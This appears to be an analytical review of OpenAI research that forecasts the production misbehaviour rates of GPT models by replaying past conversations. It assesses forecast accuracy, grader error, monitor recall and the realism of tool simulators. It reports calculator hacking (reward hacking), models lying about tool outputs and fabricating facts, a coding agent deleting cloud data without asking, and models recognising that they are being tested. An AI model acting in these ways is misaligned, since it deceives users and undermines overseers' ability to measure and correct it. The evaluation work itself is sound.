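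The four releases allow three forecasts, because each forecast starts from an older model's conversations. The researchers ran the simulation for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. GPT-5.4 was the more serious test, because they fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or promising to keep working in the background. One of the nine is evaluation awareness, which is not really misbehaviour.

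A forecast should also be compared with a simple baseline. Many rates barely change between releases, so a forecast that just reuses the old model's rates will often look accurate. Williams and colleagues used this as their previous-rate baseline.

Their other baseline comes from the Challenging Prompts evaluations that OpenAI already publishes at each launch. These consist of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, and they cover nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. Scores on them are nowhere near real rates. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, but the graders flagged harassment in only about 0.06% of its real replies. To get a forecast from these scores, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

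$$\ln q = \alpha \ln x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is the share of difficult prompts that a model fails and $q$ is its rate in production. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation.

Each line has two unknowns estimated from only three earlier models, so its forecasts are fragile. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation was clearly more accurate in that category, but a better way of converting the scores into forecasts might have narrowed the gap.

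### More common or less common?

The simplest question for a developer is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how often each misbehaviour occurred in simulations of the old and new models, then checked whether its rate in production changed in the same direction. Nine categories of misbehaviour across three releases gave them 27 changes on which to compare this method with the difficult prompts.

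| Changes in the production rate | Replayed conversations right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |
| The 13 of at least 1.5 times | 12 | 7 |
| Those 13 without extremism (10 changes) | 9 | 7 |

The paper's most impressive result is that replayed conversations got 12 of 13 predictions right, against 7 of 13 for difficult prompts, but much of the gap comes from the extremism category. No model failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so that baseline predicted no change for all three releases, and the researchers marked it wrong each time. This is a fair criticism of the prompts, which no longer distinguished between the models, but the extremism rates are tiny. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 turns would be about four replies in a sample of 200,000.

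Among the large changes, the simulation got the direction wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2. The rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 in the replays but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 in production. Tests on the difficult prompts also wrongly indicated a fall.

Counting only the changes that turned out to be large makes the method look slightly better than it is, because before release a developer has only the simulated changes to go on. According to the rounded published figures, the replays showed 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 in these nine categories. In production, 10 of the 12 went in the same direction, seven of them by a factor of at least 1.5.

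A simulated change is therefore worth investigating, but its size may differ greatly from the change in production. In the replays for GPT-5.2, unsafe help with self-harm fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, while in production it fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

### Scoring the forecast rates

Rates are harder to forecast than directions. The figures below are per 100,000 assistant turns, and the previous rate is GPT-5.2's.

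| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Previous rate | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |

One way to score these predictions is by the factor each was off by. For harassment, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.74 (63.4 divided by 36.5) and the previous rate by only 1.13, so reusing the previous rate would have been more accurate. For hate, the forecast was more accurate, off by a factor of 1.55 compared with 2.18 for the previous rate.

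For the formal tests, Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which is larger the more surprising the outcome is under a given prediction. If the graders flag $K$ of $N$ turns, a predicted probability $p$ scores

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big).$$

For rare events, the difference between two predictions has a simple approximation. Let $r$ be the realised rate, $f$ the forecast and $b$ the previous rate, all per 100,000 turns. The forecast's score minus the previous rate's score is then about

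$$r \ln\frac{b}{f} + (f - b)$$

per 100,000 turns, and a negative number means that the forecast did better. Harassment gives $63.4\ln(56.0/36.5) + (36.5 - 56.0)$, which is 27.1 − 19.5 = +7.6. Hate gives $39.0\ln(17.9/25.1) + (25.1 - 17.9)$, which is −13.2 + 7.2 = −6.0.

The differences in the two categories nearly cancel, and so do those in the other 18. The forecast had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, by 3.2 on this scale. To test whether chance could explain this average, the researchers flipped the signs of the category differences in every possible combination and counted how often the resulting average favoured the forecast at least as much as the actual average did. This happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so the trial does not support the claim that simulation beats the previous rate overall.

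It isn't strong evidence against the claim either, because this score gives most weight to common misbehaviours, and three of them swamp the rest.

| Category | Forecast | Previous rate | Realised rate | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |

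The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that the rate would halve for fabricated facts, meaning statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, but that rate rose. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average result.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and realised rates, across 60 pairs of categories and releases. But almost any sensible guess would correlate strongly with the outcome, because some misbehaviours are always a hundred times more common than others. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 if GPT-5.2's rates are used as the prediction instead. Typical errors are also similar, with OpenAI giving a median error of a factor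 of 1.5 for its forecasts over all the releases, and GPT-5.2's rates differing from GPT-5.4's by a median factor of about 1.5.

The researchers reply, reasonably, that the categories whose rates change matter most. In the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the previous rate in 8. In the other 9 categories, it was closer in 3. But a baseline that predicts no change must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11 of the first group, so it is easy to beat there. Simulation probably adds information about changes but also adds noise where nothing has changed.

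Some of that noise looks like a constant bias. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, they got 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, although the production rate was 56.0. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 therefore implied almost no change, rather than a drop of a third. A developer could correct for this by multiplying the old model's production rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. This gives 54 for harassment and 31 for hate, both closer to the outcome than the original forecasts. However, the correction would have helped in only about half of the nine categories for which the published tables include simulated GPT-5.2 rates.

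### What the researchers knew when they made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 trial, filing their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests with a public registry before seeing the results. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks and the two-week measurement window had closed. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

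After looking, they found two errors. One was in the code that turned scores on difficult prompts into rates, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. The other was a typo in the registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2, which read 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Version | When | Against the previous rate | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | Before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
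| Revised forecasts | After release, before the team saw outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | After the team saw outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts that OpenAI made before the release did not significantly beat either baseline. The revised forecasts clearly beat the difficult-prompt baseline, and still beat it after Williams and colleagues corrected it, but by much less. The p-value for the corrected comparison is 0.047, because 24 of the 512 ways to flip the signs across the nine categories gave an average at least as good as the real one. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

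With the previous rate mistyped as 74, fabricated facts would have counted heavily in the simulation's favour, since the real rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3. Correcting that one number is enough to explain why the average went from favouring the simulation to favouring the old rates. An average over 20 categories shouldn't depend so heavily on one of them, and a score that gave each category equal weight would have been less fragile.

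Revising the forecasts after release was defensible, because the researchers changed only how they made the simulation and kept the same categories, hypotheses and tests. But the registry's date stamp shows only when they filed the forecasts. Outsiders have to take the team's word that nobody had seen the production data by then, though it had been on OpenAI's servers for more than three weeks. The team disclosed two errors, both in its own favour, which makes its account easier to believe.

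A retailer that improved its method after launch could keep its original forecasts and report the scores of both sets.

### Calculator hacking

The method's other purpose is to find failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 had learned to open its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and class it as reward hacking. It was the most common misaligned behaviour they measured in GPT-5.1, and the only significant new one they know of in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 releases.

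The researchers ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, and it found calculator hacking. They conclude that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. One line of OpenAI's announcement goes further and describes the method as "able to surface calculator hacking before release", although the announcement uses the more careful wording elsewhere. The researchers ran the audit too late to warn anyone, when they already knew about the behaviour.

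The result still supports an important part of the method, because ordinary conversations brought out the model's misuse of its browser without anyone having to write a test for it. The conversations don't need to contain the misbehaviour already, only situations in which it can occur. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had GPT-5.1 continue public conversations from 2023 and 2024, long before the model existed, and calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to the one in production.

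Finding calculator hacking is weak evidence that the audit will find the next unknown failure. There was only one new behaviour to find, and it was common and left a clear trace in the model's tool calls and reasoning. An audit might easily miss something rarer or more subtle. Williams and colleagues call the result limited positive evidence about the audit's sensitivity. A developer would also need to know how many false leads such an audit produces, since an audit that flagged every odd reply would have found calculator hacking too.

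The researchers also made a prediction about GPT-5.4 before its release, though this was not a demanding test. They predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above a very low rate, and their audit of the production conversations found none. Their statistics assume that the audit never misses a new behaviour with at least 10 examples in the sample. If the audit could not detect a certain behaviour, it could miss it both before and after release, and the prediction would still appear correct.

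Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast in the trial. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, down from 11.0 with GPT-5.2. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it roughly tripled. The method seems to have been better at detecting this behaviour than at predicting how common it would be.

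### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI trained the models, designed the method, wrote the graders, held the conversation data and scored the forecasts. The results may still be right, and the researchers report several that weaken their case. But they made many choices, such as which categories to track and which version of the simulation to use, and nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis with different ones.

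No independent group seems to have replicated the trial. Doing so would be hard because the method requires recent private conversations, access to a model before its release, and production rates afterwards. Sheahan and Carroll tried the public conversations on 15 models from four companies, which shows that outsiders could run the simulation half of the method. But both work at OpenAI, and they could check their results against production rates only for OpenAI's models.

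Another developer could test the method by running it on its own traffic and publishing the forecasts that turn out wrong. Even the retailer could run a small version of this test, since it has the old conversations, can buy access to the new model, and will see the new conversations after launch. With a few thousand chats a month, it would learn about common failures, such as wrong delivery dates, but very little about rare ones, such as stolen accounts.

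### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI has kept using the method in its system cards, starting with estimates for GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) used replayed conversations with GPT-5.4 to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy. The estimate was for the model alone, and OpenAI expected users to see fewer violations because the live service has other safeguards. It called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases.

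The simulation also showed GPT-5.5 fabricating facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that this was partly an artefact of removing personal details from the conversations, which could lead the grader to flag replies wrongly. OpenAI may well be right, but these forecasts are hard to use for release decisions if a developer can always cite the method's known biases as a reason to doubt a reported increase.

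By July, OpenAI had changed its approach. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, with one of GPT-5.5, so that a bias affecting both would tend to cancel. OpenAI forecast that the new model would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content was the one category forecast to get worse, rising by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, but OpenAI judged the rate still low enough to release the model. Bad replies about mental health were forecast to fall by roughly 40%. Among misaligned behaviours, false claims to have finished a task were forecast to fall by about 30%, and the audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

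OpenAI treated a change as significant if it had less than a 10% chance of arising from noise, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. If nothing had changed in 20 categories, up to two could still be expected to appear significant by chance. The modest changes in the forecast, such as a 10% drop in concealed uncertainty, are therefore less certain than they look.

The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. This is only mildly reassuring, because the forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low. OpenAI has since fixed the replay software that it thinks caused most of that error, but only a comparison with production would show whether the fix worked.

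That comparison was missing for GPT-5.5. Williams and colleagues had argued in a forum post about the paper that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". But by the time a scorecard for GPT-5.5 was due, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the old forecasts with the new production rates. The harassment estimate fell from 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, although OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models in this category when it simulated both in the same way. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

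OpenAI says it will prioritize validation in future cards. A practical remedy would be to keep the old graders and sampling rules until the forecast has been scored, even if better versions are ready sooner. Improving a method conflicts with testing it, and a company that releases a model every two or three months will be tempted to improve the method instead.

OpenAI has reported one successful forecast for coding agents. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed coding tasks from inside the company, with a second model simulating the tool results. In the simulation, Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Live monitoring of employees' use of Sol then showed increases of similar size, though OpenAI gives no figures for that comparison. Some of the replayed tasks also came from employees' work with a near-final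 version of Sol, which gave the forecast an advantage it wouldn't have with an entirely unfamiliar model.

The same method supplied one of the main safety claims for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents as better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for seriously unwanted actions and 73 of Sol's. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, although Astra searched for credentials more often.

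Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This addresses part of the concern, but it doesn't account for suspicions that Astra didn't write down, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work inside the company, so it has the data to check this forecast as well.

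## Which mismatches with production cause the largest errors?

OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser for arithmetic. This behavior was about 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 turns instead of 1.7). People may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they asked GPT-5.2, or the replay software may not have behaved like the live service. Williams and colleagues ran one more simulation to tell these explanations apart.

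### Splitting the error in two

The forecast came from GPT-5.4 replying to people's old conversations with GPT-5.2. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers also had it reply again to its own conversations. Let $F$ be the forecast rate, $S$ the rate in this extra simulation and $P$ the rate in production. Then

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{P}.$$

The ratio $F/S$ is the input error. Both simulations use the same model and replay software, so only the conversations differ. The ratio $S/P$ is the environment error. $S$ and $P$ share the same model and source of conversations, so the difference comes from the software, tools and settings around the model. Either ratio pushes the forecast too high when it is above 1 and too low when it is below 1.

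The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. Dividing the published rates per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2, the previous release, gives examples.

| Category | Forecast | Own conversations replayed | Production | Input error | Environment error | Full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | ×1.93 | ×0.80 | ×1.55 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | ×0.78 | ×0.67 | ×0.52 |
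| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | ×0.38 | ×1.13 | ×0.43 |

Using older conversations nearly doubled the forecast for hate, and the replay software lowered it by a fifth, which left it 55% too high. Fixing only the software would have increased the error to 93%. Because two large errors can offset each other, an accurate forecast doesn't show that the simulation was realistic. For harassment, both errors lowered the forecast.

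Chance can also make the two errors appear to cancel, because the rate $S$ is the denominator of the input ratio and the numerator of the environment ratio. If the simulation used to measure $S$ happens to contain too many bad replies, the input error will look too low and the environment error too high, by the same factor. This matters most for rare behaviours, since a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 is only two or three replies in a sample of 200,000.

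### The replay environment

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of about 21, so the environment must have made it at least eight times too low.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline (the software that feeds conversations to the model and collects its replies) that differed from the one used in production. They don't identify which difference mattered, but a behaviour that depends on a browser could easily be affected, because the model can only misuse a tool in the usual way if the replay software offers it the usual tool.

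OpenAI considers the result good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change. That reasoning seems right, but the result may not hold for every release. In seven of the nine categories of disallowed content for which the published tables give all three GPT-5.2 rates, the input error was larger than the environment error. For help with violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 6.2, the replay of GPT-5.2's own conversations gave 26.2, and the production rate was 24.9. Using older conversations was enough to make that forecast about four times too low. It also explains why the forecast for sexual content went in the wrong direction.

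This calculation assumes that OpenAI used the same replay software for both GPT-5.2 simulations. If it improved the software in between, some of the error attributed to inputs came from the environment instead. Still, the main source of error plausibly depends on the behaviour, since hateful output depends heavily on what the user asks for, while false claims about tools depend on what the tools return.

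A developer can look for environment error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. Suppose the retailer's logs show that its current assistant gives a wrong delivery date in 5% of chats, but in the replay it does so in only 2%. The retailer knows that its simulation is faulty before testing the new model. The check could miss a fault in a tool that only the new model uses much. Tools whose results keep changing are also difficult to reproduce, even when the engineers know about the problem.

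### The age of the conversations

The newest GPT-5.2 conversations behind the forecast were from 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before OpenAI began measuring GPT-5.4's production rates on 12 March. Williams and colleagues chose a long window because it covers more situations and is less sensitive to the season, but they later thought the most recent conversations might have worked better.

They based this on a comparison of weekly rates. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. But for the categories with the most variation, a new model made the bigger difference. They left out GPT-5.4 because they had only two weeks of its data.

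OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was in service, so the weekly changes don't reflect only changes in users' requests. If a new system prompt caused a change, more recent conversations would help only if the replay also used the new prompt. Chance also adds to the weekly variation. The GPT-5.2 sample of about 200,000 conversations covers just over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns would appear in about three conversations a week.

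OpenAI can collect more conversations from a recent week, but a small operator may not have more to collect. Suppose the retailer's assistant loses track of a return 20 times in seven weeks of chats. The standard error of that count is about 22%. One week would contain about three cases, with a standard error of nearly 60%. The retailer should use only the last week if it thinks customers' requests have changed by more than that, as they might after Christmas, when people stop asking about deliveries and start returning things.

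### What the sample leaves out

Splitting the error can't reveal problems in conversations missing from both the forecast and the production sample. OpenAI left out the same kinds of use, such as business accounts and API traffic, before and after release, so the forecasts could be perfect for the conversations it included and still be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole.

Suppose 60% of the retailer's customers let it reuse their chats, and the assistant fails in 0.1% of those chats and 0.3% of the other customers' chats. The overall failure rate is then 0.18%. The forecast and the later check would both show 0.1%, so the retailer would have no reason to doubt them.

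These exclusions matter more if the excluded conversations differ from the rest in ways that affect the misbehaviour. People who choose a temporary chat may have more sensitive things to discuss. OpenAI excluded conversations with attachments because its software couldn't process them, but a retailer that did the same would lose most complaints about damaged goods, since customers send photographs. A company could at least run its graders on excluded traffic wherever its privacy rules allow, and publish how the results differ from those for the included traffic.

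OpenAI's later simulations of coding agents draw on a narrower set of tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used only tasks from its own employees that involved a tool call and whose files it could restore. It treats the result as an additional signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for customers, because employees and customers use the agent differently. The comparison between Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol may apply to customers better than either model's absolute rate, but only if customers' tasks don't favour one of the models.

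### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. The best-known public alternative is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account required, to people who agreed to share their chats.

These conversations differ from current use. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in 76% of them. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for creative or assisted writing and only 7% with a coding request. About 41% had more than one turn. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged over 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. The toxic messages may be partly due to people feeling freer on an anonymous website.

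Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. If the forecast were 10 cases per 100,000, an error of average size would put the real rate at about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance.

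This is a surprisingly good result for conversations that are two to three years old. But an even simpler method, reusing GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4, may do better. Its average error is about 1.8-fold (geometric mean), though the comparison is rough because the averages cover different releases. This suggests that a developer could help outsiders a lot just by publishing its last model's rates. WildChat would still be useful for behaviours that the last model didn't have.

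The errors were much larger for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, and the errors in those six were on average about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Since 95% of all the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11, a few very large errors must account for most of that average. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

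Newer public data has its own problems. *WildChat-4.8M* runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period. The study used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity. An evaluator who used the most recent conversations might replay a lot of automated traffic.

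### What outside evaluators still lack

Outsiders lack recent conversations, and most companies don't show the public a model's raw reasoning either. OpenAI's graders read that reasoning when they look for dishonesty, so Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat test with it hidden from the grader. In the misalignment categories, the mean error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Sheahan and Carroll, who included two older models, report a rise from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

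Hiding the reasoning from the grader made the error about three times as large for concealed uncertainty, an effect that the average doesn't show. A grader can often spot a false claim of finished work from the tool calls, but it can hardly tell that a confident answer hides a doubt unless it can read the reasoning.

Even professional evaluators sometimes cannot read a model's reasoning. Apollo Research could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for two days of its three-day test, but it could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's. It therefore had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when judging how often Astra recognised that it was being tested.

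OpenAI also ran its WildChat tests with its production safeguards. An outsider who buys access through the API may get a different system prompt and different filters, which would add an environment error that OpenAI's figures don't include. Without production rates, the outsider can't measure any of these errors.

Outsiders can use WildChat to compare companies' models if the grader is neutral. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to judge 15 models, and acknowledge that it may favor OpenAI's own. When they repeated the grading with o3, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

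Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to test public datasets against private traffic, so that outsiders know which forecasts to trust. A company could also run an outsider's grader on its own traffic and release only the totals, without publishing any conversations. The outsider would have to trust the company to run the grader properly.

### Errors by the grader

Grader error escapes all the comparisons above, because the same grader produces all three rates. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in a share $\theta$ of replies. The grader flags a fraction $r$ of the bad replies, called its recall, and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the good ones. The measured rate is then

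$$q = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the true rate is 40 per 100,000, the grader catches 80% of cases, and it wrongly flags 30 good replies per 100,000. It will report about 62. If the true rate doubles to 80 with the next model, the grader will report about 94, a rise of only about half.

False alarms matter this much because the behaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of the content people see breaks its rules. By the paper's calculation, if 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

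There is a standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to graders of this kind. It rearranges the formula above:

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Using it requires estimates of $r$ and $f$ from replies that people have labelled, and rare behaviours require many labels. If a grader raises no false alarms on 1,000 good replies, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000, which is higher than 19 of the 20 rates OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4.

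Having people check only the replies that the grader flagged would show how many of the flags were wrong, and would take much less work than checking every reply. At a rate of 63 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 contains about 440 flagged replies, which a small team could read in a few days.

Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among hundreds of thousands of unflagged replies. Using a second grader can reveal some of them. One toxicity classifier flagged 8.12% of the user messages in WildChat and another flagged 6.05%, but they agreed on only 3.73%. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. If nearly all the flags were right, the true share of toxic messages is closer to the 10.46% flagged by at least one classifier, and the second classifier found at most 58% of the toxic messages.

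Some graders do far worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a grader of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers detected only about a fifth of known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a grader reveals nothing about the true rate. That is a little too strong if the grader's recall is known. With a recall of one in five and no flags in 10,000 replies, the true rate is probably below 0.15%. But recall may be much lower on new kinds of failure than on the known ones used to measure it, and then the warning is justified.

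Recall can also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of human labels to correct the scores of several models assumes that the grader makes the same errors on each. This assumption might fail for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's reasoning is less revealing. OpenAI's comparison of the two found 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Assuming all of these flags were correct, Astra's advantage would disappear if the monitor's recall for Astra were less than about 47% of its recall for Sol.

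A drop this large seems unlikely for actions such as deleting stored data, which are visible without the model's reasoning, but more plausible for subtle deception. The monitor's highest severity level is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. That level has only been triggered by mistake or in synthetic tests, so OpenAI has no real examples for measuring how many such cases the monitor would miss.

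## How can tool-using agents be tested realistically without causing harm?

An agent's next step usually depends on what its last tool call returned, so replaying its work takes more than the text of a conversation. When the retailer's candidate assistant looks up an order, the test has to supply a result. Restoring the order database, the payment service and the courier's website to their state at the time of the original conversation is often impractical. Connecting the candidate to the live versions is easy, but a model that nobody has approved for release could then refund the wrong customer with real money. Williams and colleagues point out that the harms the test should forecast could happen during the test itself.

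### Letting a model play the tools

Testers can use a tool simulator, a language model that invents the results of tool calls. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) described an early version in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. When the agent being tested requests an action, such as refunding £40 on an order, software intercepts the request and passes it to the simulator. The simulator writes a plausible reply, perhaps a confirmation or an error message, and the agent continues from there. No money moves, so testers can safely let the agent make mistakes.

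The simulator's responses have to be consistent with each other. If it confirms a refund, a later lookup must show the order as refunded. Consistency gets harder to maintain as the run gets longer. The simulator also has to generate records as messy as the retailer's real ones, with duplicate accounts and partially shipped orders.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in simulation. The agent uses the live service's tool definitions and decides which tools to call and in what order. Tools that depend on stored records return invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 simulated runs takes less than ten minutes. These tests have caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading the model's tool requests.

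Most of the engineering effort at Nubank went into integration, because the tool definitions, logins and simulated customers had to match the live service as it changed. The simulation deliberately stops at the agent's tool calls, so it can show whether the agent requests the right transfer but not what the bank's systems would do with the request. Nubank therefore uses it to screen out bad versions of the agent and uses live evaluation to decide what to deploy.

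### Four aids to realism

Williams and colleagues built a more elaborate simulator to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI. They started with about 120,000 runs in which employees used Codex with GPT-5.4, sampled uniformly from the traffic for which OpenAI had the complete code. GPT-5.5 then redid the final turn of these runs, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools using four aids.

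The first is the record of the original run. If GPT-5.5 makes the same call as GPT-5.4, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can adapt the old result. The record also lets the simulator reproduce faults from the original run, such as a brief network failure, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

The simulator also gets a copy of the code as it stood at the time, inside an isolated container. When a command doesn't need the network or other outside systems, the simulator can run it on the copy and return the real output instead of making one up.

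The simulator can search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations for examples of each tool's normal output. It can also use read-only access to network services to check what a real request would probably have returned. This access prevents changes to outside records, but a search request can still carry private information, so testers should also control what the simulator sends.

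The retailer could build rough equivalents from the log of the old chat, a snapshot of its order database, past responses from the payment service and a read-only view of the courier's tracking page.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues used another copy of GPT-5.4 as a judge. The judge saw the shared opening of a run and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help by itself, and the benefits seemed to add up.

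### What the judge's score can prove

If nothing in a pair shows which ending is real, the judge can only guess and will pick the simulated one half the time, so 50% counts as parity. A higher score would mean that the judge could tell the endings apart but often mistook the simulated one for the real one, perhaps because the simulated tools behaved more neatly than it expected.

A judge's accuracy $A$ can't exceed that of the best possible judge, which is

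$$A_{\text{best}} = \frac{1 + D}{2}.$$

Here $D$ ranges from 0, when the pairs contain no usable clue, to 1, when they always contain a decisive one. A judge's accuracy sets a minimum for $D$ but no maximum, because a better judge might find clues that this one missed. Without the aids, the GPT-5.4 judge was right 88.4% of the time, so $D$ was at least about 0.77 and the simulation was clearly unrealistic. With the aids, the judge was right 50.5% of the time, which shows only that $D$ was at least 0.01.

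The judge may have missed some signs of simulation. GPT-5.4 both played the tools and judged the result, so it may not notice its own habits. The researchers had also used agents to rewrite the simulator's instructions over eight rounds until it fooled this judge more often. They strengthened the judge's instructions in the same rounds, which makes the result more convincing, but a test with a new judge from another company would be stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra later wrote that it suspected a test in 9.6% of OpenAI's coding replays, so a more capable model may notice things that GPT-5.4 doesn't.

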